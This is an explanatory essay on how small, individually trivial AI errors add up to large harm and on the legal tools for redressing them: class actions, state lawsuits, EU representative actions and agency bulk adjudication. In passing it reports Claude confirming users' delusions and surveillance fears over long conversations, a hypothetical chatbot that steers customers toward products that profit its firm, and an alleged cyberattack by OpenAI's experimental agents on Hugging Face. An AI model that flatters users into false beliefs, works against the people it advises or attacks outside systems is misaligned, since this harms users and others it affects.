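# Overseeing many small AI errors that add up to serious harm

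## How small AI errors add up and escape case-by-case review

Companies and public agencies use AI systems to answer questions, settle requests and make routine decisions, often millions of times a month. Some outputs are wrong, though most of these errors do little damage. An individually trivial error is an AI failure whose harm to one person is too small to justify a complaint, a legal claim or a review. Courts, regulators and complaint desks mostly work case by case, so they tend to miss these errors even when the harm across all users is large. Proposals for overseeing such errors include group lawsuits, bulk decisions by agencies, penalties based on random samples, pooled complaint reports and legal duties on the system as a whole.

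An invented example shows the arithmetic. An online shop uses an AI assistant to decide refunds, 10 million of them a month. In 1 decision out of 200 the assistant sets the refund $12 too low. That makes 50,000 errors a month, and customers lose $600,000 between them, or $7.2 million a year. The general formula is:

total harm = number of uses × error rate × average harm per error

$600,000 = 10,000,000 × 1/200 × $12

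The average loss per decision is six cents. A customer who asks for ten refunds a year has about a 5% chance of losing $12 at least once. The total loss is proportional to each factor, so a shop that halves its error rate but triples its refunds causes 50% more harm.

### Three ways of adding up

One customer's missing $12 doesn't affect the next customer, so the total refund loss is the sum of the individual losses. They can be added because they are all in dollars. A wrong date and a piece of bad medical advice have no common unit, so adding them gives a count of errors rather than an amount of harm.

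Small effects can also accumulate in one person until they cross a threshold. A single flattering reply from a chatbot has little effect. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, that single instances of distorted belief may seem innocuous and still compound, because someone who acts on a false belief ends up in circumstances that the belief has shaped. Multiplying the harm of one reply by the number of replies is therefore a poor way to estimate the total, since the hundredth reply may do more damage than the previous ninety-nine together.

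Small losses can also add up to damage something many people share, such as the supply of free websites. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, answer many questions without a click, and each lost visit costs a publisher very little advertising money. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomized field experiment in which the overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and a travel blog, The Planet D, that shut down after losing 90% of its traffic. Correct overviews take away visits too, so this is more a case of small harms adding up than of small errors.

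Differences between groups are even harder to see. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (Lu, 2024) describes a risk-prediction algorithm that denied medical treatment to Black patients in poor health. Each denial was serious for the patient, but on its own it looks like a judgement about one person's condition, and the pattern appears only when someone compares groups. The refund example can hide a similar pattern. Suppose a tenth of the shop's customers write in a second language, and the assistant underpays 3% of their refunds. That accounts for 30,000 of the month's errors. The other 20,000 are spread across 9 million decisions, a rate of 1 in 450. The overall error rate is still 1 in 200 and the total loss is still $600,000, but customers who write in a second language face more than thirteen times the risk of an error that other customers do.

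### Wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test Google's AI overviews with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI built. According to The Star's reprint of the Times article, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved the overviews to a newer model. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

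Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to a company blog post cited in Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. If all 5 trillion produced an overview, a 9 percent error rate would mean 450 billion wrong answers a year. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of searches show an overview and estimated 225 billion a year. The newspaper estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour but did not state what share of searches it assumed show an overview.

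Estimates of the share of Google searches that show an AI summary vary a good deal. Pew Research Center found a summary on 18% of the searches it studied in March 2025. By July 2026 the analytics firm Similarweb put the share at about 43% and its competitor Semrush at about 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Xu and colleagues found only 13.7% in March and April 2026, but they used trending queries, about half of them on sports. In their data, the share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions.

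| Share of searches with an overview | Where the share comes from | Wrong overviews a year, at 9% | Wrong overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | upper limit | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% | assumption by Chandler | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 48% | Semrush, in Search Engine Roundtable | 216 billion | 25 million |
| 43% | Similarweb, in Search Engine Roundtable | 194 billion | 22 million |
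| 18% | Pew Research Center, March 2025 | 81 billion | 9 million |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending queries | 62 billion | 7 million |

The July 2026 shares are probably the best guide to current use. They also show that the total number of errors can rise while the error rate falls. Similarweb's earlier share of about 15%, combined with the October 2025 error rate of 15%, gives roughly 113 billion wrong overviews a year. The later share and lower error rate give 194 billion. The comparison is rough because the dates of the shares and the accuracy tests do not match exactly, but the growth in exposure clearly outweighs the gain in accuracy.

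Google spokesperson Ned Adriance rejected the test, saying that the study had "serious holes", that the benchmark itself contained wrong answers, and that the questions did not resemble real searches. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replied for Oumi that the scores of Google's models on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on the fact-checked version that Google prefers. That difference still matters, because three points is a third of a 9% error rate. The complaint about unrealistic questions seems even stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had failed in a pre-screening, which raises the failure rate.

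According to Webb, the 9% error rate is based on the 1,609 overviews that Oumi was able to assess, out of 4,326 searches. Webb also reports that on the 158 questions Oumi could compare across both rounds, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%. An error rate of 6% would cut every total in the table by a third. The totals also don't measure how much harm the overviews add, because people get wrong answers from ordinary websites too, and Oumi did not test how often.

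Newer studies define errors differently. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model check each one against the full text of the cited pages. Of these claims, 4.1% contradicted a cited page or had conflicting sources, and another 7.0% had no support in the cited text. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,610 health questions in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. Physicians had written a marking scheme for each question. Where the scheme named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews contained such a claim. These were hard questions, with a median length of 31 words, and a language model did the marking, so the 22.2% does not apply to health searches in general.

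Even the share of claims without support in their sources differs widely between the three studies. Xu and colleagues found 11% (including contradicted claims), Oumi found 33%, and Agnoli and colleagues found about 43% among the statements they could check. The gap is partly due to differences in subject matter and partly to how each study tested for support. Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on the cited pages, while Oumi looked only at the passages the links pointed to. Any estimate that multiplies an error rate by 5 trillion therefore needs to state what counts as an error.

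None of this work measures the last factor in the formula, the average harm per error. One overview in Oumi's test said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when the right year was 1986. In the health study, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages supported. The wrong museum date is almost harmless, but the instruction could change what a family does that night. A total that counts each as one error measures exposure, and nobody has published the data needed to turn it into a measure of harm.

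### Rare events among hundreds of millions of users

Chatbot companies have published much lower rates for much more serious matters. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites this rate alongside the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had. Together, the two figures imply about 560,000 people a week.

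That number counts people who may be unwell, including anyone in a manic episode who received a sensible reply, so it doesn't measure AI errors. OpenAI also warned that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives because these events are so rare, and that some users appear in more than one risk category. Estimating the number of errors from the 560,000 people would require knowing what share of replies were bad. OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of undesired replies in such conversations by 65%, but did not give the starting rate. It also reported that the updated model behaved as desired in 92% of a set of test conversations, but it had chosen these for their difficulty and cautioned that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

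Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring what the AI system itself does. They ran 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 through automated classifiers. They found severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. They calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. This measures only the potential for distortion, because the researchers could seldom see what a user went on to believe. They found signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower bound because people who act on bad guidance may never return to the chat to mention it.

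Many of the severe cases built up gradually. In one group of conversations, users shared suspicions of surveillance with Claude over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof. A reviewer who read only one of those replies might find it merely careless.

### Where a small error drops out of view

People can complain about an error only if they notice it. A customer who receives a $31 refund instead of $43 will notice only if they know what the refund should have been, and people often use an assistant to avoid working that out. Search users seldom check either. Chandler reports a Pew finding that people who saw an AI summary clicked on a link inside it in just 1% of visits. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, did catch an overview that denied the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. But Punwasi had just read a news story about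 the death, and a headline directly beneath the overview contradicted it. Most errors are harder to spot. Overviews are also hardest to check on high-risk health questions, where checking matters most. Agnoli and colleagues found that 17.6% of overviews on these questions had no citations, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

User ratings can be a misleading measure of a chatbot's quality. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that relied on ratings to measure quality would count some of these conversations among its best.

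A customer who does notice may decide that recovering $12 isn't worth the trouble. If a complaint takes half an hour and the customer values that time at $25 an hour, complaining costs $12.50, which is more than the customer would get back. A lawsuit is even less practical. Lawyers call a valid claim that costs more to bring than it can recover a negative-value claim. For the wrong museum date, there is no money to recover.

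The few remaining complaints go to reviewers who each see only minor cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 10 underpaid customers notices and 1 in 20 of those complains. Customers then notice 5,000 of the 50,000 errors and complain about 250. If the shop has 50 people handling complaints, each sees about five a month, mixed in with everything else. A conscientious employee pays the $12, apologises and closes the file. That is the right way to treat the customer, but all the refunds together return only $3,000 of the $600,000. None of the employees has a reason to ask whether the complaints share a cause, or whether they come mostly from customers writing in a second language.

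A reviewer may not be able to reproduce the error. Google's system can generate a new overview for each search, so the same query can return a wrong answer and, seconds later, a right one. Lu says this kind of opacity and a lack of accountability let seemingly minor AI harms grow by making them harder to detect and correct.

Public records have a similar gap. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two databases to which people submit reports of AI failures. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the databases are therefore unlikely to include harms that accumulate without a triggering event. Legal duties to report AI incidents generally apply only to harms far more severe than a $12 loss.

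### Whether trivial losses can equal a grave one

One ethical objection to adding up small losses is that nobody experiences the total. The formula treats 50,000 customers who lose $12 each the same as one customer who loses $600,000. But the one customer may lose a home, while none of the 50,000 loses anything of much importance. On this view, losses should be compared person by person, and no number of $12 losses outweighs the one customer's ruin, just as no number of mild headaches would justify leaving a person to die.

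One reply is that some small harms add up to a grave loss for a single person or business. A publisher can survive losing one visit but may close after losing nine in ten. A user may dismiss one false confirmation but make major life decisions after the fiftieth. The objection doesn't apply to these cases, but it still applies to the refund example, where few customers lose enough to be seriously harmed.

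In that case, the better reply is that the shop keeps $7.2 million a year of its customers' money, and a regulator can object to that without claiming that any customer suffered badly. Xu and colleagues describe a comparable imbalance in search. At least half of the pages that the overviews cite carry display advertising and lose income each time a reader doesn't click through, while Google's own sponsored advertisements still appear on the results page. This reply doesn't work when nobody gains from the error, as with the museum date.

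Also, the objection applies only to a choice between many trivial losses and one grave loss. An inspector who has time for only one file should probably choose a system that wrongly cut off one patient's insulin over the refund assistant, whatever the totals are. But if the shop could stop the underpayments with a $50,000 software fix, no one would suffer a grave loss in exchange, and the right comparison is between that cost and the $600,000 a month.

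## The case for letting injured people sue together

A customer who has lost $12 won't sue the shop, but a year's underpayments come to $7.2 million, enough to pay for lawyers and expert witnesses. A class action lets a few people sue for that total on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, and the result binds everyone in the group who doesn't opt out. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in 2026 that class actions will play an important part in enforcing rules on AI and could address some wrongs that nobody can prove alone.

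The case for suing together starts with negative-value claims, which cost more to bring than they would recover. A claim can have negative value because the loss is small, as with the refunds, or because proof is expensive. A valid claim for $100,000 is worth bringing if the case costs $30,000 but not if it costs $200,000. Proving what an algorithm did can easily raise the cost that much. The plaintiff may need the company's internal records, tests of the software and experts to interpret the results, and the software may belong to an outside vendor that fights to keep it secret. The problem therefore also affects people whose losses would ordinarily justify a lawsuit.

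A class action spreads these costs. If the case against the shop cost $2 million, that would be about $3.33 for each of the year's 600,000 underpayments.

Public officials could bring such cases instead, but Wilf-Townsend expects them to miss many because so many companies use AI and agencies with limited staff tend to pursue the most obvious violations. He adds that the people a system harms often know about it before any official does, but that seems wrong for individually trivial errors, which most people never notice. A class action can still work if one person finds the pattern. In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants began filing class actions before the end of the year, though few could have told from their own rent that software had influenced it.

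### One algorithm, many decisions

A US class action can go ahead only if a judge certifies the class. When the members want money, the judge must usually find that their cases share important questions and that these outweigh the questions particular to each member. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women accused Wal-Mart of discrimination in pay and promotion. The Supreme Court refused to let them sue as a class, largely because local managers had discretion over those decisions, so proof that one manager had discriminated would not help show that another had.

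Wilf-Townsend argues that if Wal-Mart had made those decisions with a single algorithm, the women would have had a much better case for certification. Their experts could have tested the algorithm for bias and their lawyers could have questioned the company's choice to use it, and the answers would have mattered to everyone in the class. Doctors and other medical providers are now suing MultiPlan on similar grounds. Its automated tool helps an estimated 100,000 health plans set what they pay for treatment.

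AI can also make a class harder to certify. A brokerage that once gave every customer the same leaflet may now use a chatbot that gives each one different advice. If customers allege deception, the court may have to examine what the chatbot told each of them. Many chatbots also vary their answers at random. New York City's chatbot for businesses told one reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, then told ten of the reporter's colleagues that they didn't. Wilf-Townsend warns against overstating this problem, since human salespeople vary what they say too. The difficulty is new only where AI replaces something uniform, and matters only if the variation affects the legal claim.

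The case for suing together over the refund assistant is mixed. All the refunds come from one system, but each depends on the item, the price and the customer's account of what went wrong. The shop would argue that many customers got less because they had returned damaged goods. A precise refund policy would help the customers, because a corrected program could recalculate every refund from the shop's records.

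Wilf-Townsend describes a similar method for a negligently designed cancer-screening algorithm. Experts would run every patient's data through a better algorithm to find the patients the first one misdiagnosed. A judge would have to accept one algorithm's output as evidence of another's mistakes, and courts have often hesitated to accept statistical proof in class actions. The court would also need to determine whether each missed diagnosis led to an injury.

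### Wrongs that nobody can prove alone

Sometimes statistics can show that a group includes victims, but no recalculation can identify them. This is called a probabilistic wrong. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a brokerage that is legally required to put its customers' interests first uses a chatbot to recommend investments, some of which earn the firm more than others. The chatbot steers 5,000 customers to the high-profit products, while surveys and expert evidence suggest that fair advice would have sent only 4,000 there.

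The bias accounts for about 1,000 recommendations, but nobody can tell which. The same customer might get different advice on a second try. A fair chatbot wouldn't settle the matter either, since two fair systems can treat the same person differently. Wilf-Townsend suggests working out the damages for 1,000 people and dividing the money among all 5,000:

share of a full award = (actual − expected) ÷ actual = (5,000 − 4,000) ÷ 5,000 = 20%

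Suppose that 20,000 customers used the chatbot, and that the customers affected by the bias lost $500 each, for a total of $500,000. How much the firm must pay then depends heavily on the legal rule.

| Rule | Customers who receive money | Payment to each | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer must show that the bias probably caused their loss | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Customers share the damages in proportion | 5,000 | $100 | $500,000 |
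| The law presumes that bias caused every high-profit recommendation | 5,000 | $500 | $2.5 million |
| Everyone who used the chatbot gets a fixed $500 | 20,000 | $500 | $10 million |

Only the proportionate rule makes the firm pay for exactly the harm it did. Each customer has a 20% chance of being a victim, so each loses under the usual civil standard of proof, which requires a chance above 50%. The firm could steer another 3,000 customers the wrong way and still owe nothing, because no customer's chance would exceed that threshold.

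The proportionate rule compensates individuals inaccurately. The 1,000 victims recover a fifth of their losses, and 4,000 other people get $100 each for advice that a fair chatbot would also have given them. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed a similar rule in 1984 for injuries from toxic products, and courts have been reluctant to adopt it. The damages also depend on how many customers fair advice would have sent to those products, which nobody can observe. If the firm's experts persuade the court that the number is 4,500 rather than 4,000, the damages fall by half.

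Only smaller biases need a special rule, because the ordinary standard of proof works when the bias is large enough. Customers of the shop who write in a second language receive 1 million refund decisions a month, of which 30,000 are too low. At the other customers' error rate of 1 in 450, only about 2,200 would be too low. The disparity accounts for roughly 93% of these underpayments, so any underpaid customer in this group could say that it probably caused theirs.

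A court may dismiss a case before the plaintiffs can argue any of this. In *Newman v. Google*, video creators alleged that YouTube's algorithm discriminated by race. The judge called the general idea plausible but dismissed the case in 2023, after six attempts at a complaint. The allegations didn't suggest that these creators had themselves experienced discrimination. The company usually holds the data that would reveal a group-level pattern, and plaintiffs can seldom demand it until a court lets their complaint proceed.

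An aggregate wrong is harder still, because it exists only when we consider conduct towards many people together. Wilf-Townsend imagines a class of authors who have each written one unsuccessful book. A company has unlawfully trained a language model on all their books, and the authors claim the profits. The model would have been too poor to sell if the company had left out all the books, but it would have worked just as well without any single one, so no author can trace any of the profit to their own book.

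US law generally treats a class as a bundle of individual claims, so people who have no individual claim can't gain one by joining together. Wilf-Townsend thinks judges might adapt the rules on unjust profits, which are flexible, but other areas of law would probably need legislation. The underpaid shoppers don't need either change, since each already has a valid claim for $12.

### Liability for developers and for using a banned system

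Legislators can make group claims easier by placing liability on the company that developed a system. Thousands of employers may use a hiring tool in different ways, but the developer designed it once, so everyone it affected can rely on the same evidence about the design. In copyright cases, for example, whether a company trained its model on an author's book is a fairly simple question if the records exist, but whether the model's output copies the book too closely may need a separate judgement for each work.

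Developers risk paying for other companies' choices. Wilf-Townsend contrasts a steel beam, whose manufacturer or builder is usually liable if it fails, with a word processor, whose user is liable for writing a false advertisement on it. A refund assistant could resemble either. If the shop had instructed a general-purpose model to keep refunds low, a suit against the model's developer would target the wrong company.

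Legislators can also ban the use of a certain kind of system, whatever it decides. In *Baker v. CVS*, for example, a job applicant alleged that the pharmacy chain's AI-scored video interviews amounted to a lie-detector test, which Massachusetts bans as a condition of employment. On this theory, applicants have to show only that they took the test, not that it kept them from getting the job. The potential damages were $500 each.

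This removes most of the individual questions, but the bill can be enormous. If the shop had to pay $500 to each of the month's 50,000 underpaid customers, it would owe $25 million for a loss of $600,000. If it had to pay $500 for every decision by an unlawful assistant, it would owe $5 billion. A company facing such a sum might go back to human staff who make more mistakes. Wilf-Townsend recognises this problem and says that most automated decision-making will show some bias, so the law should consider how much is acceptable instead of rejecting every tool. Fixed awards seem best suited to systems that nobody should be using.

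### Workday and RealPage

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a developer can be held liable for decisions its customers make. Job applicants allege that Workday's software, which helps employers sort applications, discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026 a ruling allowed the applicants' claims under California law to continue because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

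The court must now decide whether the applicants can continue to sue together. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed a group claim for age discrimination, which each person must choose to join, and more than 15,000 have. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse to certify the other proposed classes, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says the classes would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. It also says that two companies built the three features at issue, that each employer sets them up differently, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

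Wilf-Townsend's account would predict these arguments, and some are stronger than others. According to Workday, applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak evidence, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, and a biased tool would change how often this happens to different groups. Workday makes a more serious claim that the plaintiffs' expert had no age data and gave no opinion on causation. A probabilistic wrong is hard to prove without group statistics.

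The tenants who sued RealPage have got further. They alleged that landlords used its software to coordinate rents instead of competing. The software was allegedly doing what the landlords wanted, so this wasn't an AI error, but one algorithm spread a loss over a very large number of people. RealPage denied wrongdoing and, according to Fortune (2025), said landlords used its software on fewer than 10% of US rental units.

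On October 15, 2026, a federal court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants in the RealPage rent-pricing class action, worth $359,925,000 in total. The deadline for claims is January 29, 2027, according to Hausfeld, one of the law firms for the tenants (*RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*). A legal expert quoted in Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, said the deal was not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing. The case continues against other defendants (Robins Kaplan, *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*).

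The settlements are substantial, but they leave two legal questions open. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided whether they broke the law. It approved the class only for the purposes of settlement, so nobody knows whether the tenants could have kept their class together at a contested trial. The case also took about four years, during which the refund assistant would have underpaid customers by $28.8 million.

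### Contracts that rule out class actions

Many companies' terms ban class actions and require customers to take disputes to private arbitration one person at a time. In *AT&T v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. California's courts had refused to enforce many such bans in consumer contracts, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal arbitration law overrode them. The majority pointed out that AT&T's terms were generous, because a customer who won more than the company's last offer would get at least $7,500. That helps someone who knows about the overcharge and is willing to pursue it. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, asked what rational lawyer would take on a $30.22 claim.

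Lawyers responded with mass arbitration, filing thousands of individual claims at once. Companies' terms often require the company to pay most of the fees for each claim. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate the claims of more than 5,000 couriers, at a cost of roughly $9.5 million in fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 claims.

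Suppose 10,000 underpaid customers filed claims against the shop, and its terms required it to pay $500 in fees for each. It would face a $5 million bill over $120,000 in refunds. The fees would give the customers a lot of bargaining power, but that power would have little to do with how much harm the shop did. Companies have responded with terms that group similar claims and decide a few of them first, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce one such scheme in *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024).

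Mass arbitration also can't help people who never realise they have a claim, because lawyers have to sign up each client. For unnoticed errors, it is a poor substitute for a class action that includes everyone automatically. Sometimes customers can avoid arbitration. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to order arbitration in a proposed class action over automatic renewals of SuperGrok, xAI's paid AI subscription, because the company's sign-up page hadn't made its terms conspicuous enough.

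### People without a concrete injury

Federal courts can award damages only to people who have suffered a concrete injury. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied this rule to an automated system with a high error rate. TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared people's first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, without checking dates of birth or any other data. It wrongly flagged 8,185 class members as possible matches, but had sent the reports of only 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period in question.

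The Supreme Court held that only these 1,853 people could recover damages for the company's careless matching. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no lender or car dealer had seen it. The majority thought the risk that someone would see it later wasn't enough.

The underpaid shoppers would meet this requirement, because each has lost money. Someone who read the wrong opening date for a museum and didn't act on it almost certainly wouldn't. The ruling also threatens laws that punish the use of a banned system, since a person may have encountered the system without suffering any further harm. In *Baker*, the court accepted that failing to give applicants a legally required notice was an injury in itself, but suggested that this might not cover people who never took the test.

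*TransUnion* creates a particular problem for proportionate damages because the Supreme Court said that every class member must have standing to recover individual damages. In the brokerage example, nobody can say which 1,000 of the 5,000 customers have it. Plaintiffs could reply that biased advice injures everyone who receives it, whatever product they end up with. That argument looks plausible where the firm owes its customers loyalty, but much weaker for an ordinary chatbot. Plaintiffs could also sue in state courts, which aren't bound by the federal standing rule. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in dissent that the ruling might merely move such cases there.

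### Low claim rates and lawyers' fees

Even when a class action succeeds, many victims may get no money. Many settlements require people to file a claim, and few do. A 2019 study by US Federal Trade Commission staff found that in the median case, 9% of people who received a notice filed a claim. The average was only 4% when larger cases were given more weight. Lawyers also take a share of the settlement, typically about 25% in the federal class settlements from 2006 and 2007 that the legal scholar Brian Fitzpatrick examined.

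Suppose the shop pays a year's losses of $7.2 million into a fund, and that each of the 600,000 underpayments involved a different customer. The lawyers take a 25% fee of $1.8 million, which leaves $5.4 million. If 9% of the customers claim $12 each, they receive $648,000, and about $4.75 million goes unclaimed. Where that money goes matters more than the lawyers' fee. If it returns to the shop, the shop keeps most of what it took. If the 54,000 claimants share it, they get $100 each in total, far more than they lost.

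The shop can avoid both outcomes because it knows which customers it underpaid and how they paid. It could credit each of them without requiring a claim. A search engine with no record of who relied on a wrong answer couldn't do that. Courts sometimes give unclaimed money to a charity with a related purpose, which doesn't compensate the victims but stops the company from keeping the money.

Defenders of class actions can also argue that having to pay gives a company a reason to avoid errors, no matter who receives the money. This argument assumes the settlement reflects the real loss. However, class lawyers may prefer an early, cheap deal that covers their own fees well, and a customer with $12 at stake has little reason to watch them. Judges must approve the deal, but they usually hear from two sides that both want it.

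Tenants in the RealPage case will probably also receive modest sums. If 10 million people shared the settlement fund equally, each would get about $36 before fees. The US Justice Department's separate settlement with RealPage restricted its use of landlords' confidential data but required no damages and no admission of wrongdoing, according to Fortune. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a judge approved that settlement in May 2026. Without the class action, the federal case would have left tenants with no money.

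### Representative actions in the European Union

The EU relies on approved organisations, rather than self-appointed class members and their lawyers, to bring collective lawsuits. Under its Representative Actions Directive of 2020, organisations such as consumer associations can sue over violations of listed EU laws, which now include the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The legal blog Transformative Private Law explains how much this helps people harmed by an AI system.

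An association can ask a court to stop a practice without consumers' permission or proof that anyone lost money, which suits trivial errors well. Compensation is more difficult. Each member state chooses whether its residents must opt in or are included unless they opt out, and people who live in other countries must always opt in. For a $12 loss, the state's choice probably decides the result, because customers who never notice an underpayment won't sign up. The rules for damages claims under the EU's data protection law are stricter still and require each person's authorisation.

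The directive also protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover a worker whom an automated scoring system has underrated or a benefit claimant whom an algorithm has wrongly flagged for fraud. Some groups are hard even to describe to a court, because their members share only a model's prediction that they are likely to default or easy to persuade. The AI Act repeatedly refers to risks for "groups of persons" but gives such groups no compensation procedure of their own.

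The refund customers are consumers, so an association could sue for them. The AI Act would probably add little, because it doesn't class shop refunds as a high-risk use. Ordinary consumer law, which the directive also covers, would be more useful. Transformative Private Law proposes opt-out actions for widespread harms, with claimants grouped into categories to make payment manageable. It would also make it easier for an organisation to show that it represents the people affected. In a Dutch privacy case against the software companies Oracle and Salesforce, "likes" on a web page helped to show this. For the refunds, opt-out would make by far the biggest difference.

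### Lawsuits by US states

A state attorney general can sue without forming a class, and customers' arbitration agreements generally don't bind the state. Many consumer protection laws also let the state seek a penalty for each violation without proving what each person lost. Some regulators can order refunds themselves.

On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Most of the harms in the complaints are grave, such as encouragement of suicide, but they include poor tax advice too. The states also object to the claim that the product is "trustworthy and reliable". Texas sued on October 23, seeking up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models, according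 to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026).

These cases avoid much of the difficulty with personalised outputs. ChatGPT gives its users millions of different answers, but OpenAI made the same public statements to all of them. A state could take the same approach to the refund assistant if the shop had advertised full and fair refunds. The state would still need evidence that the promise was false, so someone would have to measure the error rate.

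Penalties per violation can be far out of proportion to the harm. At $10,000 for each wrong refund, the shop would face up to $500 million a month, more than 800 times what its customers lost. If the court counted one misleading sentence on the website as a single violation, the maximum would be $10,000, about what the shop gains from the errors in twelve hours. Judges can choose a sum below the maximum, but they still have a very wide range to choose from because violations can be counted in different ways. Penalties also generally go to the state instead of the customers.

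Attorneys general choose which cases to bring, and most of them are elected. Ken Paxton of Texas was in a close Senate race when he sued OpenAI, Smalley notes. This has no bearing on whether the claims are true, but it suggests that officials will favour cases voters care about, which are unlikely to involve $12 errors. California's lawsuit of November 2026 concerns a far more dramatic event. The state attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July OpenAI's experimental AI agents launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

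One of California's legal theories could still matter for small harms. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance. Public nuisance law protects a community as a whole, so the state doesn't have to build its case from residents' individual claims. It is therefore one of the few existing doctrines that might fit many small harms that add up, though California is using it here against a single large incident.

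State lawsuits and class actions can also interfere with each other. In July 2026 the judge in the RealPage litigation ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders, but not damages for their residents, because the class settlements barred those claims (Law360, *IN RE* page for the case). A class settlement that pays too little can therefore stop a state from recovering more for the same people.

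## The case for agencies deciding similar claims in bulk

Government agencies already decide large numbers of small disputes over benefit claims, medical bills and veterans' pensions, work that lawyers call mass adjudication. In the United States they hear almost twice as many cases a year as all the federal courts, according to Michael Sant'Ambrogio and Adam Zimmerman in *Inside the Agency Class Action*. But they usually decide cases one at a time, and the queues can be long. By 2014 almost 500,000 cases were waiting at the office that hears Medicare billing appeals, and veterans were later waiting four years on average for disability benefits.

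Sant'Ambrogio and Zimmerman, both law professors, first argued in 2012 that agencies should borrow class actions and related procedures from the courts. One proceeding could then settle thousands of similar claims, which would cost less and make it less likely that two people with the same claim get different answers. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, hired them to study the idea. They found that more than seventy agencies and specialised courts have rules allowing some form of grouping, but very few use it. ACUS's *Aggregation of Similar Claims in Agency Adjudication* (2016) recommends that agencies start looking for claims they could group.

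Agencies have some advantages over courts here. When the Supreme Court objected to statistical shortcuts in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, it relied on a statute about federal court rules, which doesn't bind agencies. A regulator can also open its own investigation and demand a company's records, which gives it the data that plaintiffs often need before a court will hear them.

### From a shared question to a payment

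Suppose a consumer agency had the power to decide refund disputes and received 5,000 claims against the shop. Its staff would first look for a question that has the same answer in every claim, such as whether the assistant deducted a $12 restocking fee that the shop's policy doesn't allow. Whether a coat was torn before the customer posted it back would need a separate answer for each claim. ACUS recommends public electronic dockets, which help officials and claimants spot shared questions, and suggests sending claims that share a question to the same adjudicator or panel.

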